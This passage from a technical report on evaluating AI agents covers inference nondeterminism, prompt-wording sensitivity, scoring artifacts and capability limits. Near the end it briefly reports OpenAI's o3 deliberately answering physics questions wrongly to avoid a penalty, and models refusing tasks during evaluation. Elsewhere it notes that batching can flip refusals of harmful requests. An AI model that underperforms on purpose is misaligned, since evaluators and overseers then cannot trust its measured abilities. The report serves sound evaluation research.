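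Estimates of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary widely with the model and the load. At the launch of SGLang's deterministic mode, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent for a small model on one GPU, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that the time per token was 1.6 to 6.3 times normal in SGLang and 2.8 to 10.3 times normal in vLLM, with the worst ratios on overloaded servers. Their own system keeps the fast kernels but stops the batch from influencing which ones the server uses, and it takes only 4 to 17 percent longer than normal.

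Deterministic requests can also slow down service for users who did not ask for determinism. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a case in which one deterministic request joined a batch and forced all the others onto the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56 percent. This gives commercial providers a reason not to offer a deterministic mode on shared servers.

Whoever starts the server has to switch the mode on, so customers of a commercial API cannot. Bjarnason and colleagues used Devstral-2 through its developer's hosted service, and it varied at temperature zero. Users of GPT-6 Astra and Claude 5 Sonnet cannot set the temperature to zero.

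### Hardware and numerical precision

Differences in hardware add to the effect of the batch. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They tested each set-up in BF16, FP16 (another 16-bit format, with slightly finer steps) and FP32, which uses 32 bits.

The largest effect was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the BF16 figure corresponds to fewer than three problems. The length of the model's answers to a given problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.0 points,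 although the text of more than 90 percent of the answers differed between set-ups, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32.

Higher precision makes near-ties much less likely to flip, but it does not guarantee identical outputs because the order of addition can still vary. It also doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. This uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32, and less than 3.4 percent of answers differ at all.

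### From changed text to changed results

The result is often the same even when the text changes. Xin and colleagues gave a Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding at three levels of server load. The wording of the solution changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Accuracy was 93.7, 93.9 and 94.0 percent, so the gains and losses from changed answers almost cancelled out.

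Tool calls seem about as robust. Qi and colleagues varied the batch for 188 requests that each required a function call, and the call changed in two. But an agent makes many calls in a row. If each of 50 calls independently had this risk of roughly 1 percent, about 41 percent of runs would contain at least one changed call.

Batching can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar found that batching actually changed the model's behaviour in about 0.16 percent of cases. Even at that low rate, a provider handling millions of requests would see such changes regularly. In a follow-up on 55 suspicious cases, standard vLLM reproduced 22 of the changes, and its batch-invariant mode reproduced none.

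### Coding agents at temperature zero

Bjarnason and colleagues did half of their 60,000 runs on SWE-Bench-Verified at temperature zero. The table compares these runs with those at each model's recommended temperature. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean score at zero | Change from recommended temperature | Standard deviation, recommended | Standard deviation, zero |
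|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 22.3 | −1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 20.4 | −11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 19.2 | −15.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.8 | +0.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 35.4 | +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Ten runs per configuration are too few to show that the scores varied more at temperature zero, but there is no sign that they varied less.

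Once two runs have split, it makes no difference to the outcome whether a tiny rounding difference or sampling separated them. Greedy decoding did delay the split, but it still came very early for a run with many tool calls. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56, and for Qwen3-32B from 9 to 32.

The arithmetic may not cause all of this variation. Bjarnason and colleagues mention that the timing and results of tool calls can also differ between runs. Repeating the experiment with batch-invariant kernels would have separated these sources, but they did not do so.

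At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, far more than chance can explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. Suppose, for example, that an agent chooses between three plans with probabilities of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and only the most probable plan fails. Sampling then succeeds 60 percent of the time, while greedy decoding always fails. On other tasks the most probable plan will be the right one, so a lower average means that greedy decoding did worse overall, but the experiment does not show why. Devstral-2's score hardly changed, but its recommended temperature of 0.2 is already close to zero.

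Setting the temperature to zero may make the tested agent weaker than the one people use without making its score steadier. It also exaggerates the effects of wording. Repeated runs at temperature zero, such as those by Rabanser and colleagues, still show computational nondeterminism but exclude sampling noise.

### A case with little variation

Scores at temperature zero can also be quite stable. *MemCode* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system for agents that rewrites long conversations as short facts and looks up the relevant ones when a question arrives. Using GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, the system answered the 1,540 questions of LoCoMo, a benchmark about long conversations, six times. Its scores ranged from 77.9 to 78.7 percent, a difference of 13 questions, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points.

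LoCoMo scores vary less partly because the benchmark has three times as many questions as SWE-Bench-Verified has tasks, and averages over more questions vary less. This would reduce a standard deviation of 1.5 points to about 0.85, which explains only part of the difference. Far fewer of the LoCoMo questions also had an uncertain outcome. By the variance formula, their average p(1 − p) is roughly 0.02, compared with 0.11 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym at temperature zero.

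The structure of the task is a likely reason. After the lookup, the model answers each question in a single call, with about 70 words on average, whereas a coding agent makes a long series of calls and each result influences the next. In the memory system, a changed sentence in one stored fact affects only the questions that need that fact, and the grader accepts any phrasing of the right answer. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations. They suspect the remaining variation comes from the hosted service, borderline cases in writing facts and answers, and the language model that does the grading.

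Even here, small groups of questions were less stable. On the 96 open-ended questions, the score ranged from 43.8 to 50.0 percent.

### Determinism, reproducibility and reliability

Determinism, reproducibility and reliability are different properties, though people often treat them as one. A system is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A result is reproducible if other people can rerun the test and get the same result. An agent is reliable if it dependably does its job.

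A deterministic server does not make results reproducible elsewhere. The system by Xin and colleagues gives matching outputs only when the model, hardware, software and settings are the same. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, found that switching from BF16 to FP16 on the same machine was enough to change the reply to the same prompt. A result can also be reproducible without determinism. If one laboratory measures a success rate of 64 percent over many runs and another gets 63 percent, the second has confirmed the finding, even if no two runs were alike.

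Determinism does not make an agent reliable either, although SGLang lists "Improves reliability and user experience" among the benefits of its deterministic mode. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, that mode gave the same text at every load, but its accuracy was 93.6 percent, no better than the 93.7 to 94.0 percent of the standard mode. Users who repeat a question get the same answer each time, even if it is wrong.

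A booking agent that fails one time in three because of sampling noise will either always cancel a particular booking or always refuse when it runs on a deterministic server with a fixed seed. Two thirds of possible seeds still lead to success. An operator could search for a seed that works, but it would help only with that exact request. A different name or date changes the token scores, and the same random numbers then select different tokens.

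Fixed seeds can also mislead evaluators. SGLang's deterministic mode uses the seed 42 unless the user supplies another. Someone who runs an agent ten times with this setting, in an environment that also repeats exactly, gets the same run ten times, so the measured variation is zero and the estimate of the success probability is no better than after the first run. To get independent runs that others can repeat, the evaluator has to use a different seed for each run and record it.

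### Where determinism is useful

Determinism is useful when someone needs to reproduce a run. A developer debugging a scaffold can change one line and know that any difference in the run comes from that change. Tool results must also stay the same, because a new clock time or an altered web page changes the model's input. The vLLM project lists debugging as a main use of its batch-invariant mode.

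Determinism also helps with audits. If a company claims that a certain model produced a certain output, an auditor with the same set-up can run the request again and compare the two outputs bit for bit. After an accident, investigators could replay the agent's decisions in the same way. A replay shows what the agent did in that run, but not how often it would do so.

The strongest evidence that rounding differences matter comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates attempts at a task, a program scores them, and a trainer makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable. The trainer usually recomputes the token probabilities with different software from the server that generated the text, so its rounding differs. In one experiment by Xin and colleagues, only 1 to 48 percent of the probabilities matched exactly. In another, which used a training recipe known to be unstable,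 the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 within about 200 steps with ordinary arithmetic, but rose to 0.84 when the trainer and server used identical arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and could prevent it with either identical arithmetic or a statistical correction for the mismatch.

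## Sensitivity to how the task is worded

Two customers who want the same thing rarely ask for it in the same words. Input sensitivity is a difference in an agent's probability of success between wordings of the same request. A single changed output is not enough to show input sensitivity, because sampling noise or computational nondeterminism could also cause the change.

### A token at 51 percent

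Suppose the outcome of a cancellation request depends on the first token of the agent's reply. If the token is "Checking", the agent looks up the fare and makes the refund, but if it is "Unfortunately", the agent refuses. With one wording of the request, "Checking" has a probability of 51 percent and "Unfortunately" 49 percent, and with a second wording these probabilities are reversed.

With greedy decoding, the agent always succeeds on the first wording and always fails on the second. At temperature one, it succeeds in 51 percent of runs with the first wording and 49 percent with the second, a difference that an evaluator would need about 10,000 runs of each wording to have an 80 percent chance of detecting. The rewording shifts the model's probabilities by the same two points in both cases, but greedy decoding makes the effect look much larger. At an intermediate temperature of 0.2, the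 success rates would be 55 and 45 percent.

Greedy decoding can also hide a large effect of rewording. If a rewording lowers the probability of "Checking" from 95 to 55 percent, greedy decoding picks it under both wordings, but when sampling at temperature one, the failure rate rises from 5 to 45 percent.

If an operator runs the agent at temperature zero, the refusal is a real failure, and every customer who uses the second wording will encounter it. But the flip doesn't show how strongly the model responds to wording in general. On another task, the same rewording may push a near-tie the other way and turn a failure into a success.

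Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested whether wording matters beyond sampling noise. Four models answered questions from three benchmarks in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the rate was 6.6 percent with the same wording and 17.2 percent with different wordings. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1 percent of the questions right, so correctness could vary very little.

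When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings instead of using the same wording each time, the chance of at least one success rose by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points, and the chance that all five succeeded fell by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. Testing with one repeated prompt therefore underestimates what a model can do for a user who rephrases after a failure, and overestimates how reliably it works for users who word the same task differently.

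### What counts as the same task

An admissible rewording keeps the task, the information and the correct answer the same. The table shows whether each of five changes to an invented request meets this test. The request is "Please cancel booking K7M2 and refund my card."

| Change | Example | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "Please cancle booking K7M2" | Yes, but a typo in the booking code would change the information |
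| Synonym | "Call off" instead of "cancel" | Yes, but "credit" instead of "refund" would ask for something else |
| Reordered options | The agent sees the customer's bookings in a different order | Yes, unless the customer asked for "the first one" |
| Changed tone | "Cancel K7M2 and refund my card. NOW!" | Usually, unless the policy sends angry customers to a member of staff |
| Added criterion | "Cancel K7M2, but only if I get the full fare back" | No, because the right action may now be to leave the booking alone |

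If rewording a request adds a criterion for success, the two versions are different tasks, so an agent's failure on the new version doesn't measure its input sensitivity. Evaluators can add a criterion without noticing. For example, an agent told to "answer in one sentence" may leave out a refund amount to save space, and then fail because the grader searches the reply for that amount.

Tone is the hardest of the five to judge because it sometimes carries information. Even when tone is irrelevant, a changed answer does not prove that tone caused the change, since a neutral rewording might have done the same. *Compared to What?* (2026) examines this problem in experiments that change one feature of a prompt and attribute any difference in the output to that feature. Of 14 effects that were statistically significant when compared with repeated answers to the original prompt, 12 were no longer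 significant when compared with answers to ordinary paraphrases. The second test also uses a different, more demanding statistic, so the choice of baseline explains only part of the drop. To test whether anger matters, an evaluator should still compare the angry message with several calm rewordings.

### How studies check that the meaning is unchanged

Researchers usually generate rewordings with software or a language model and then check a sample. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accepted a change if the expected answer stayed the same and the question still contained everything needed to reach it. They focused most on typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words, which are the most likely to damage a question. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of these changes and flagged five. Splitting a phrase such as "greater than" can break the logic of a question,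 and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous.

Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 in 94 percent of cases. GPT-5 objected to only 0.2 percent of the examples, so unless the smaller sample was unusual, most of the disagreements must have been cases where the experts saw a problem and GPT-5 did not. The true share of damaged questions could therefore be several percent, which is as large as some of the effects the study was designed to measure.

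Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write the rewordings, removed near copies, and kept only those that language-model judges considered equivalent to the original. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the procedure on 97 to 98 percent of them. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter filter. One model rewrote 285 questions, two others judged each rewrite independently, and an objection from either one excluded it. This left 262 questions, and the researchers found no change of meaning in the 50 they read themselves.

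Rewordings that pass strict filters tend to be mild. Language models also write in a more uniform style than people do, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that model-written paraphrases may even make a question easier. A test built from such paraphrases can miss difficulties that real customers' wording would cause.

### Brittlebench

The October 2026 version of Brittlebench applies 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks, which cover subjects from school science to graduate-level physics. The changes fall into four groups:

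- Word-level changes are typos, deleted function words, merged or split words, and extra spaces.
- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt.
- Added context gives the model a persona, an emotional appeal or a restatement of the question.
- Paraphrases replace words, rearrange the grammar or rewrite the question freely.

The table gives the largest drop in accuracy that any change in each group caused, in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks.

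| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

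These are the worst cases within each group, so they are larger than typical effects. The 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 come from inserting runs of up to ten spaces at random places in the text, which few users would do. Typos lower its score by 4.3 points, and the average drop over all six word-level changes is 3.2 points. Even the typos are heavy, since by default every word has a 50 percent chance of being selected, and so does every character within a selected word.

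Paraphrases made little difference to seven of the eight models. The exception was GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Its score fell by between 3.6 and 5.7 points under each of ten very different changes, from spaces around punctuation to complete rewrites. Losses this similar may have a single cause unrelated to the particular wording, though Romanou and colleagues do not investigate this.

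They also ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after each change, and the ranking changed in 63 percent of cases. This figure counts any swap, including one between models that started almost level, such as the two 70B Llama models, whose average scores were less than two points apart. It therefore gives good reason to distrust a narrow lead on a leaderboard but little reason to distrust a wide one.

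The variance formula for repeated runs also applies to wording, with p replaced by a, the share of a question's variants that the model answers correctly. The average of a(1 − a) is the wording variance, and the variance of a between questions is the task variance. Wording accounted for about half of the total variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. Each variant was run only once, so these shares include run-to-run variation and are upper limits on the effect of wording for the changes tested. A harsher set of changes would raise them.

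The share of one half is compatible with paraphrases that lower scores by less than a point, partly because typos and padding contribute most of the variation and partly because changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. If rewording 100 questions turns ten correct answers into wrong ones and nine wrong answers into correct ones, the score falls by one point, although 19 results have changed. Faghih and colleagues found, using paraphrases alone, that the median model answered 37 percent of the questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Since the models gave one greedy answer per wording, some of these questions will be near-ties like the one at 51 percent.

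Newer models have superseded all eight of those in Brittlebench, and there is little evidence on their successors. *Magenta* (2026) describes a system that checks mathematical reasoning with the proof checker Lean, and includes a small test on the 30 problems of a 2026 mathematics competition. Paraphrasing the problems lowered the score of K2-Horizon-375B from 90.0 to 86.7 percent and that of a much smaller version from 80 to 70 percent. The larger model's drop amounts to one problem, which could easily be run-to-run variation. With the proof checker's help, both models solved all 30 problems in both the original and paraphrased wording. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, four models showed no statistically reliable shift on the accepted rewrites, but less careful rewording could still have an effect.

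### Rigid answer matching

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that superficial formatting choices could move a score by as much as 76 points, a result cited in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers have since asked whether such swings come from the models or from the way evaluators score the answers.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the requested answer format but not the questions. They first scored the results with each benchmark's customary automatic method. For multiple-choice questions, this method takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as the model's choice, without using a written reply. They also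 scored the results by having a language model read each written reply and decide whether it matched the correct answer.

For some models, the scoring method strongly affected how much accuracy varied across prompt templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model graded the replies, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the four open models, switching to this grading also raised the agreement between model rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings.

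Automatic grading can also produce stable rankings without a language model as judge. On a mathematics benchmark whose grader used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions, rankings had an agreement of 0.96. The problem was therefore rigid matching rather than automatic grading itself.

A separate experiment by Janeiro and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained one small model on English text and another on a Spanish translation, so both training sets contained the same facts. The English model led by 5.3 points on a set of easy science questions when scores were based on the probability each model gave the listed answers. When the models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 percent. Such low scores leave less room for a gap, but the result suggests that the first method measured familiarity with a phrase as well as knowledge.

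### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies' conclusions seem to conflict largely because the studies changed different things in the prompt. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variance to prompt changes, while Hua and colleagues call prompt sensitivity largely an artifact of evaluation. The 12 templates used by Hua and colleagues contain no typos, stray quotation marks or missing words, so stable results across them are not evidence about the changes that did the most damage in Brittlebench. Both studies tested paraphrases by a language model and found small effects on average scores, with GPT-5 as the exception.

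Scoring explains some of the rest. Brittlebench lets a model reason freely but counts only the letter it puts inside a required tag, so a correct answer outside the tag scores zero. The results of the smallest Llama model suggest that this happened often. When the prompt included a few worked examples, padding with quotation marks lowered its average score to 10.7 percent. Random guessing would score 20 to 25 percent on questions with four or five options. A model that scores so far below that is either systematically avoiding the right answers or failing to give answers that the software can read, and the second is far more likely.

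Brittlebench also contains a partial test of this explanation for Claude Opus 4.5. In the main results, three word-level changes (typos, deleted function words and runs of spaces) lowered the model's score by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate analysis of step-by-step reasoning, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question for which they could not extract an answer. The same changes then lowered the score by 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it, so about half of the original effect remained. The two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently, so unreadable answers may not explain all of the difference between their results.

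The human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also limits the paper's conclusion. Annotators graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 percent of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence of stability. But for the other 27 percent, correctness depended on the template. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, that share was 48 percent. The models used greedy decoding, so near-ties probably explain some of these changes, but rigid matching cannot, because people graded the answers.

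Rigid scoring therefore exaggerates the effect of wording on average scores, most of all for small models. It does not explain the remaining loss from typos, or why so many individual questions change from right to wrong. Disagreement remains about whether to call current models robust, and the answer depends on whether one cares about the average or about a particular task.

For agents, a formatting error is often a real failure. If a scaffold accepts tool calls in only one exact form, a call in any other form does nothing, and a customer who is owed a refund won't get it, even if the agent's intention was sensible. Brittlebench reports a similar case in HumanEval, a programming test, where word-level changes to the prompts reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37 to 1 percent. The model had copied broken words from the prompt into its code, writing "numbe r" for "number". Its logic was often intact,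 but a user would still have received a program that did not run.

### Questions without a right answer

Evaluators also ask models for their opinions, for instance to find out whether a model has a political leaning. Such questions have no correct answer, so they have no success probability. The nearest equivalent to input sensitivity is a change in how often the model gives each answer when the question is reworded.

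Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three sets of questions about politics and values. They tested models from four families at temperature zero. For each question and type of change to the prompt, they computed the share of variants that produced the most common answer. This measures consistency rather than success, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 1.

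The average score was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for questions of opinion. The two scores were almost the same when words were replaced with synonyms (0.938 and 0.933). The difference was larger with paraphrased instructions (0.938 and 0.888) and larger still with changes of layout (0.873 and 0.743). Spelling mistakes did little harm to either type of question, unlike in Brittlebench, but Kamal and colleagues used only small mistakes that kept the question readable.

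Changing the order of the options had by far the largest effect, with scores of 0.485 and 0.328, but these scores may be misleading. When the researchers replaced letters with other symbols, they converted the answers back before comparing them. For reordered options, they mention only keeping track of the correct answer, and opinion questions have no correct answer. If they compared letters without converting them, a model that chose the same option every time would look inconsistent whenever that option changed letter, for example from A to C.

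The smaller gaps for paraphrases and layout do not depend on this problem. Kamal and colleagues suggest that when a question has no correct answer, a model may use the wording as a cue for how to respond. A simpler explanation, which could also be true, is that "agree" and "disagree" are almost equally likely, so a tiny shift reverses the apparent opinion. Sampling many answers at an ordinary temperature would show whether the model strongly favored one answer or was close to evenly split.

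### A small model and a choice of tools

Many agent systems hand routine decisions to small, cheap models. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap*, tested whether seven such models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, were good enough for four of these decisions, including choosing the right tool for a request. Each model used greedy decoding and received the instructions in their original wording and in three neutral paraphrases.

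Llama 3.2 1B chose the correct tool in 91.3 percent of cases under one wording and 55.1 percent under another. With several hundred test cases, chance differences between requests cannot explain a gap of 36 points. An evaluator who had tried only the better wording would have found that the model exactly met the required score of 0.913. This is an extreme case, as the other six models' scores on the same task changed by only about 1 to 6 points.

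A second decision was whether to approve a computer command without asking a person. Under the original wording, Qwen3 0.6B approved only 1.2 percent of the dangerous commands, but it also referred nearly all the safe ones to a person. Under two of the paraphrases, it approved every command. It distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones little better than chance under any of these wordings. The wording changed the model's default response, so the low rate of dangerous approvals under the original wording was not evidence that the model could recognise dangerous commands.

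Rewording the task changed the scores but not the overall verdict. Hu and Ramachandran set a minimum standard for each decision, based on simple methods that do not use a language model, and required each model to exceed it by more than the statistical uncertainty. None of the 112 combinations of model, task and wording passed.

### A proposed mechanism

Rewording a prompt changes the numbers that a language model receives, even if the change seems trivial to a person. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain mathematically why this difference carries through to the output. The model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The remaining layers turn h into a probability π(y) for each possible next token y.

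Take two prompts with the same meaning and hidden states h₀ and h₁. For small differences, the change in the logarithm of the token's probability is approximately

log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇ log π(y | h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The gradient ∇ describes how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in each number of the hidden state. A standard result, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits the size of the right-hand side to the product of two lengths:

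|log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log π(y | h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If either length were close to zero, the rewording could have almost no effect. But the limit would have to be very small to prevent a flip like the one in the booking example, because a fall from 51 to 49 percent changes the log probability by only 0.04.

Liu and Chu measured the length of the gradient and the distance between prompts with the same meaning in 11 models with at most 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank from the early layers to the late ones, but the distance grew from almost zero to about 70, and the product of the two also grew. An image classifier, by contrast, moves pictures of the same class closer together in most of its layers. Liu and Chu argue that language models do not gather equivalent prompts in this way, so nothing forces the resulting probabilities to agree. When they set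 the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the measured sensitivity fell.

This explanation is weaker than it looks. A high limit on the change in probability does not mean that the change is large. The approximation also holds only for small distances, while the main finding is that the distances become large. The comparison with the image classifier is uneven because the researchers scaled every list of numbers to length one for the classifier, so that no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 shows that they did not do the same for the language model. Setting the difference to zero partway through the model would reduce the difference at the end under almost any theory, because the later layers would have less of a difference to pass on.

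Their comparison of different kinds of change is more useful. Typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, while replacing up to three words with synonyms moved it least. Liu and Chu's explanation is that a synonym usually replaces one familiar token with another, while a misspelled word breaks into fragments that the model has seldom seen together. The much larger models in Brittlebench follow the same order. Typos lowered their scores by between 4.3 and 9.3 points, while paraphrases lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5.

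## Capability limits and how to recognise them

An agent that has reached a capability limit has a success probability near zero with every admissible wording and every reasonable scaffold. The probability is rarely exactly zero, because the temperature formula gives every token some chance. Unless the software discards the least likely tokens, the model could still produce a correct solution by chance.

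### "Cannot", "can sometimes" and "can when asked the right way"

Suppose four agents attempt the same booking task in three wordings, then again with a calculator added to the scaffold. The table gives their success probabilities in percent.

| Agent | "Cancel" | "Call off" | "Withdraw" | Average with a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot do the task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Can sometimes do it | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
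| Can when asked the right way | 95 | 5 | 5 | 35 |
| Can with the right tool | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

An agent that can sometimes do a task and an agent that needs the right wording can have the same average score, so we cannot distinguish them by that score alone. An agent that needs a calculator seems to have a capability limit until someone gives it a calculator.

Which scaffolds are reasonable is partly a matter of judgement. A calculator is reasonable, since a human clerk would have one. A program that works out the refund and passes it to the agent would also raise the score, but the program would be doing the part of the task that the model could not. This difference matters for a claim about the model, though a company that only wants correct refunds may not care about it.

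### How much repeated failure proves

Setting the chance of k failures in a row, (1 − p)^k, to 5 percent gives the largest success probability that k failures leave plausible:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

After one failure, p_max is 95 percent. It falls to 45 percent after five failures, 26 percent after ten, 9.5 percent after 30 and 3 percent after 100. For large k, it is close to 3/k. An evaluator who sees no successes in five runs therefore cannot rule out a success rate of 40 percent.

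Whether a small remaining chance of success matters depends on how often someone can retry. If each attempt has a 3 percent chance of succeeding, 100 independent attempts will include at least one success about 95 percent of the time, which is useful to anyone who can tell which attempt succeeded.

The bound also holds only for the wordings and scaffolds that the evaluator tried. An agent that fails all 30 runs of one wording may still succeed with another. If the 30 failures cover six wordings with five runs each, the 9.5 percent bound applies to the average over the six, while the success probability for any one wording could be as high as 45 percent.

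### Guessing and pass@k

Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket qualifies for a refund, and the grader checks only for "yes" or "no". An agent that answers by coin toss has a 97 percent chance of being correct at least once in five runs and a 3 percent chance of being correct in all five. With enough attempts, an agent will solve any task that can be guessed, so a high pass@k on such tasks is not evidence of ability.

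If the customer instead asks for the exact refund, which could be any amount up to $500, there are 50,000 possible answers to the cent. Five random guesses would include the right one about once in 10,000 times. An agent that gets the amount right in one run out of 20 is unreliable, but it is almost certainly not guessing. For tasks like this, pass@k is good evidence that the agent can sometimes find a solution. The agent's success probability has to be compared with that of guessing, which varies by task.

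An agent can also pass a task without even guessing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned empty responses to τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38 percent of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks ask for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The empty agent does the same thing every time, so its pass@k and pass^k are both 38 percent for every k. Running a do-nothing agent once therefore reveals a problem that repeated runs cannot.

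Zhu and colleagues call a task valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability under test. They recommend requiring answers too complex to guess and using an automatic solver to show that each task has a solution. They also advise checking trial runs for odd results. For example, if agents consistently fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible.

### When a better scaffold removes the limit

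*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that mistakes in actions that change the database, such as cancellations and refunds, predicted failure on τ-bench much better than mistakes in looking things up. The paper's scaffold therefore intervenes before such actions. It reminds the model of the relevant rules, asks the simulated customer to confirm the planned action, and removes old material from the context.

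On a corrected version of the airline tasks, this raised the score of Qwen3-Thinking-235B from 58.5 to 78.2 percent, averaged over three runs. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 72.1 to 80.3 percent and GPT-5 from 78.9 to 82.0 percent. Part of the gain comes from the customer, who gets a chance to object to a mistake. But in a separate comparison, reminders and a cleaned-up context alone raised Qwen3's score from 58 to 68 percent. Some of its failures under the standard scaffold could therefore have been mistaken for capability limits.

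An agent that is able to do a task can also fail it repeatedly because its token budget is too small, or because it refuses or fails on purpose. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, collected cases in which the logs of agent runs contained important information missing from the scores. In one, cybersecurity agents kept improving as their token budgets grew by orders of magnitude, so failure at a small budget did not show that an agent would fail at a larger one. In others, models refused tasks and the grader scored the refusals as failures. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because good results might lead to a penalty.

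### Model and scaffold in a study of AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the idea that scaffolds matter. It reports more than 25,000 runs of scientific agents in eight domains. Some tasks, such as setting up a molecular simulation, mostly required the agent to carry out a known procedure. Others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, required it to form and test hypotheses. The main runs used temperature zero.

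The researchers first estimated each model's abilities from separate test questions, with the formula

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ turns the result into a probability. The paper estimated knowledge and reasoning separately for each model and domain, then fitted a second statistical model to predict success on the full tasks.

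Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 percent of the variance that this second model explained. The combination of the task's domain and breadth accounted for 30.1 percent, the scaffold for 1.5 percent and the level of detail in the tool descriptions for 0.1 percent. The abstract attributes the 41.4 percent to the "base model", but the figure is for estimated reasoning ability, which can differ between domains as well as between language models.

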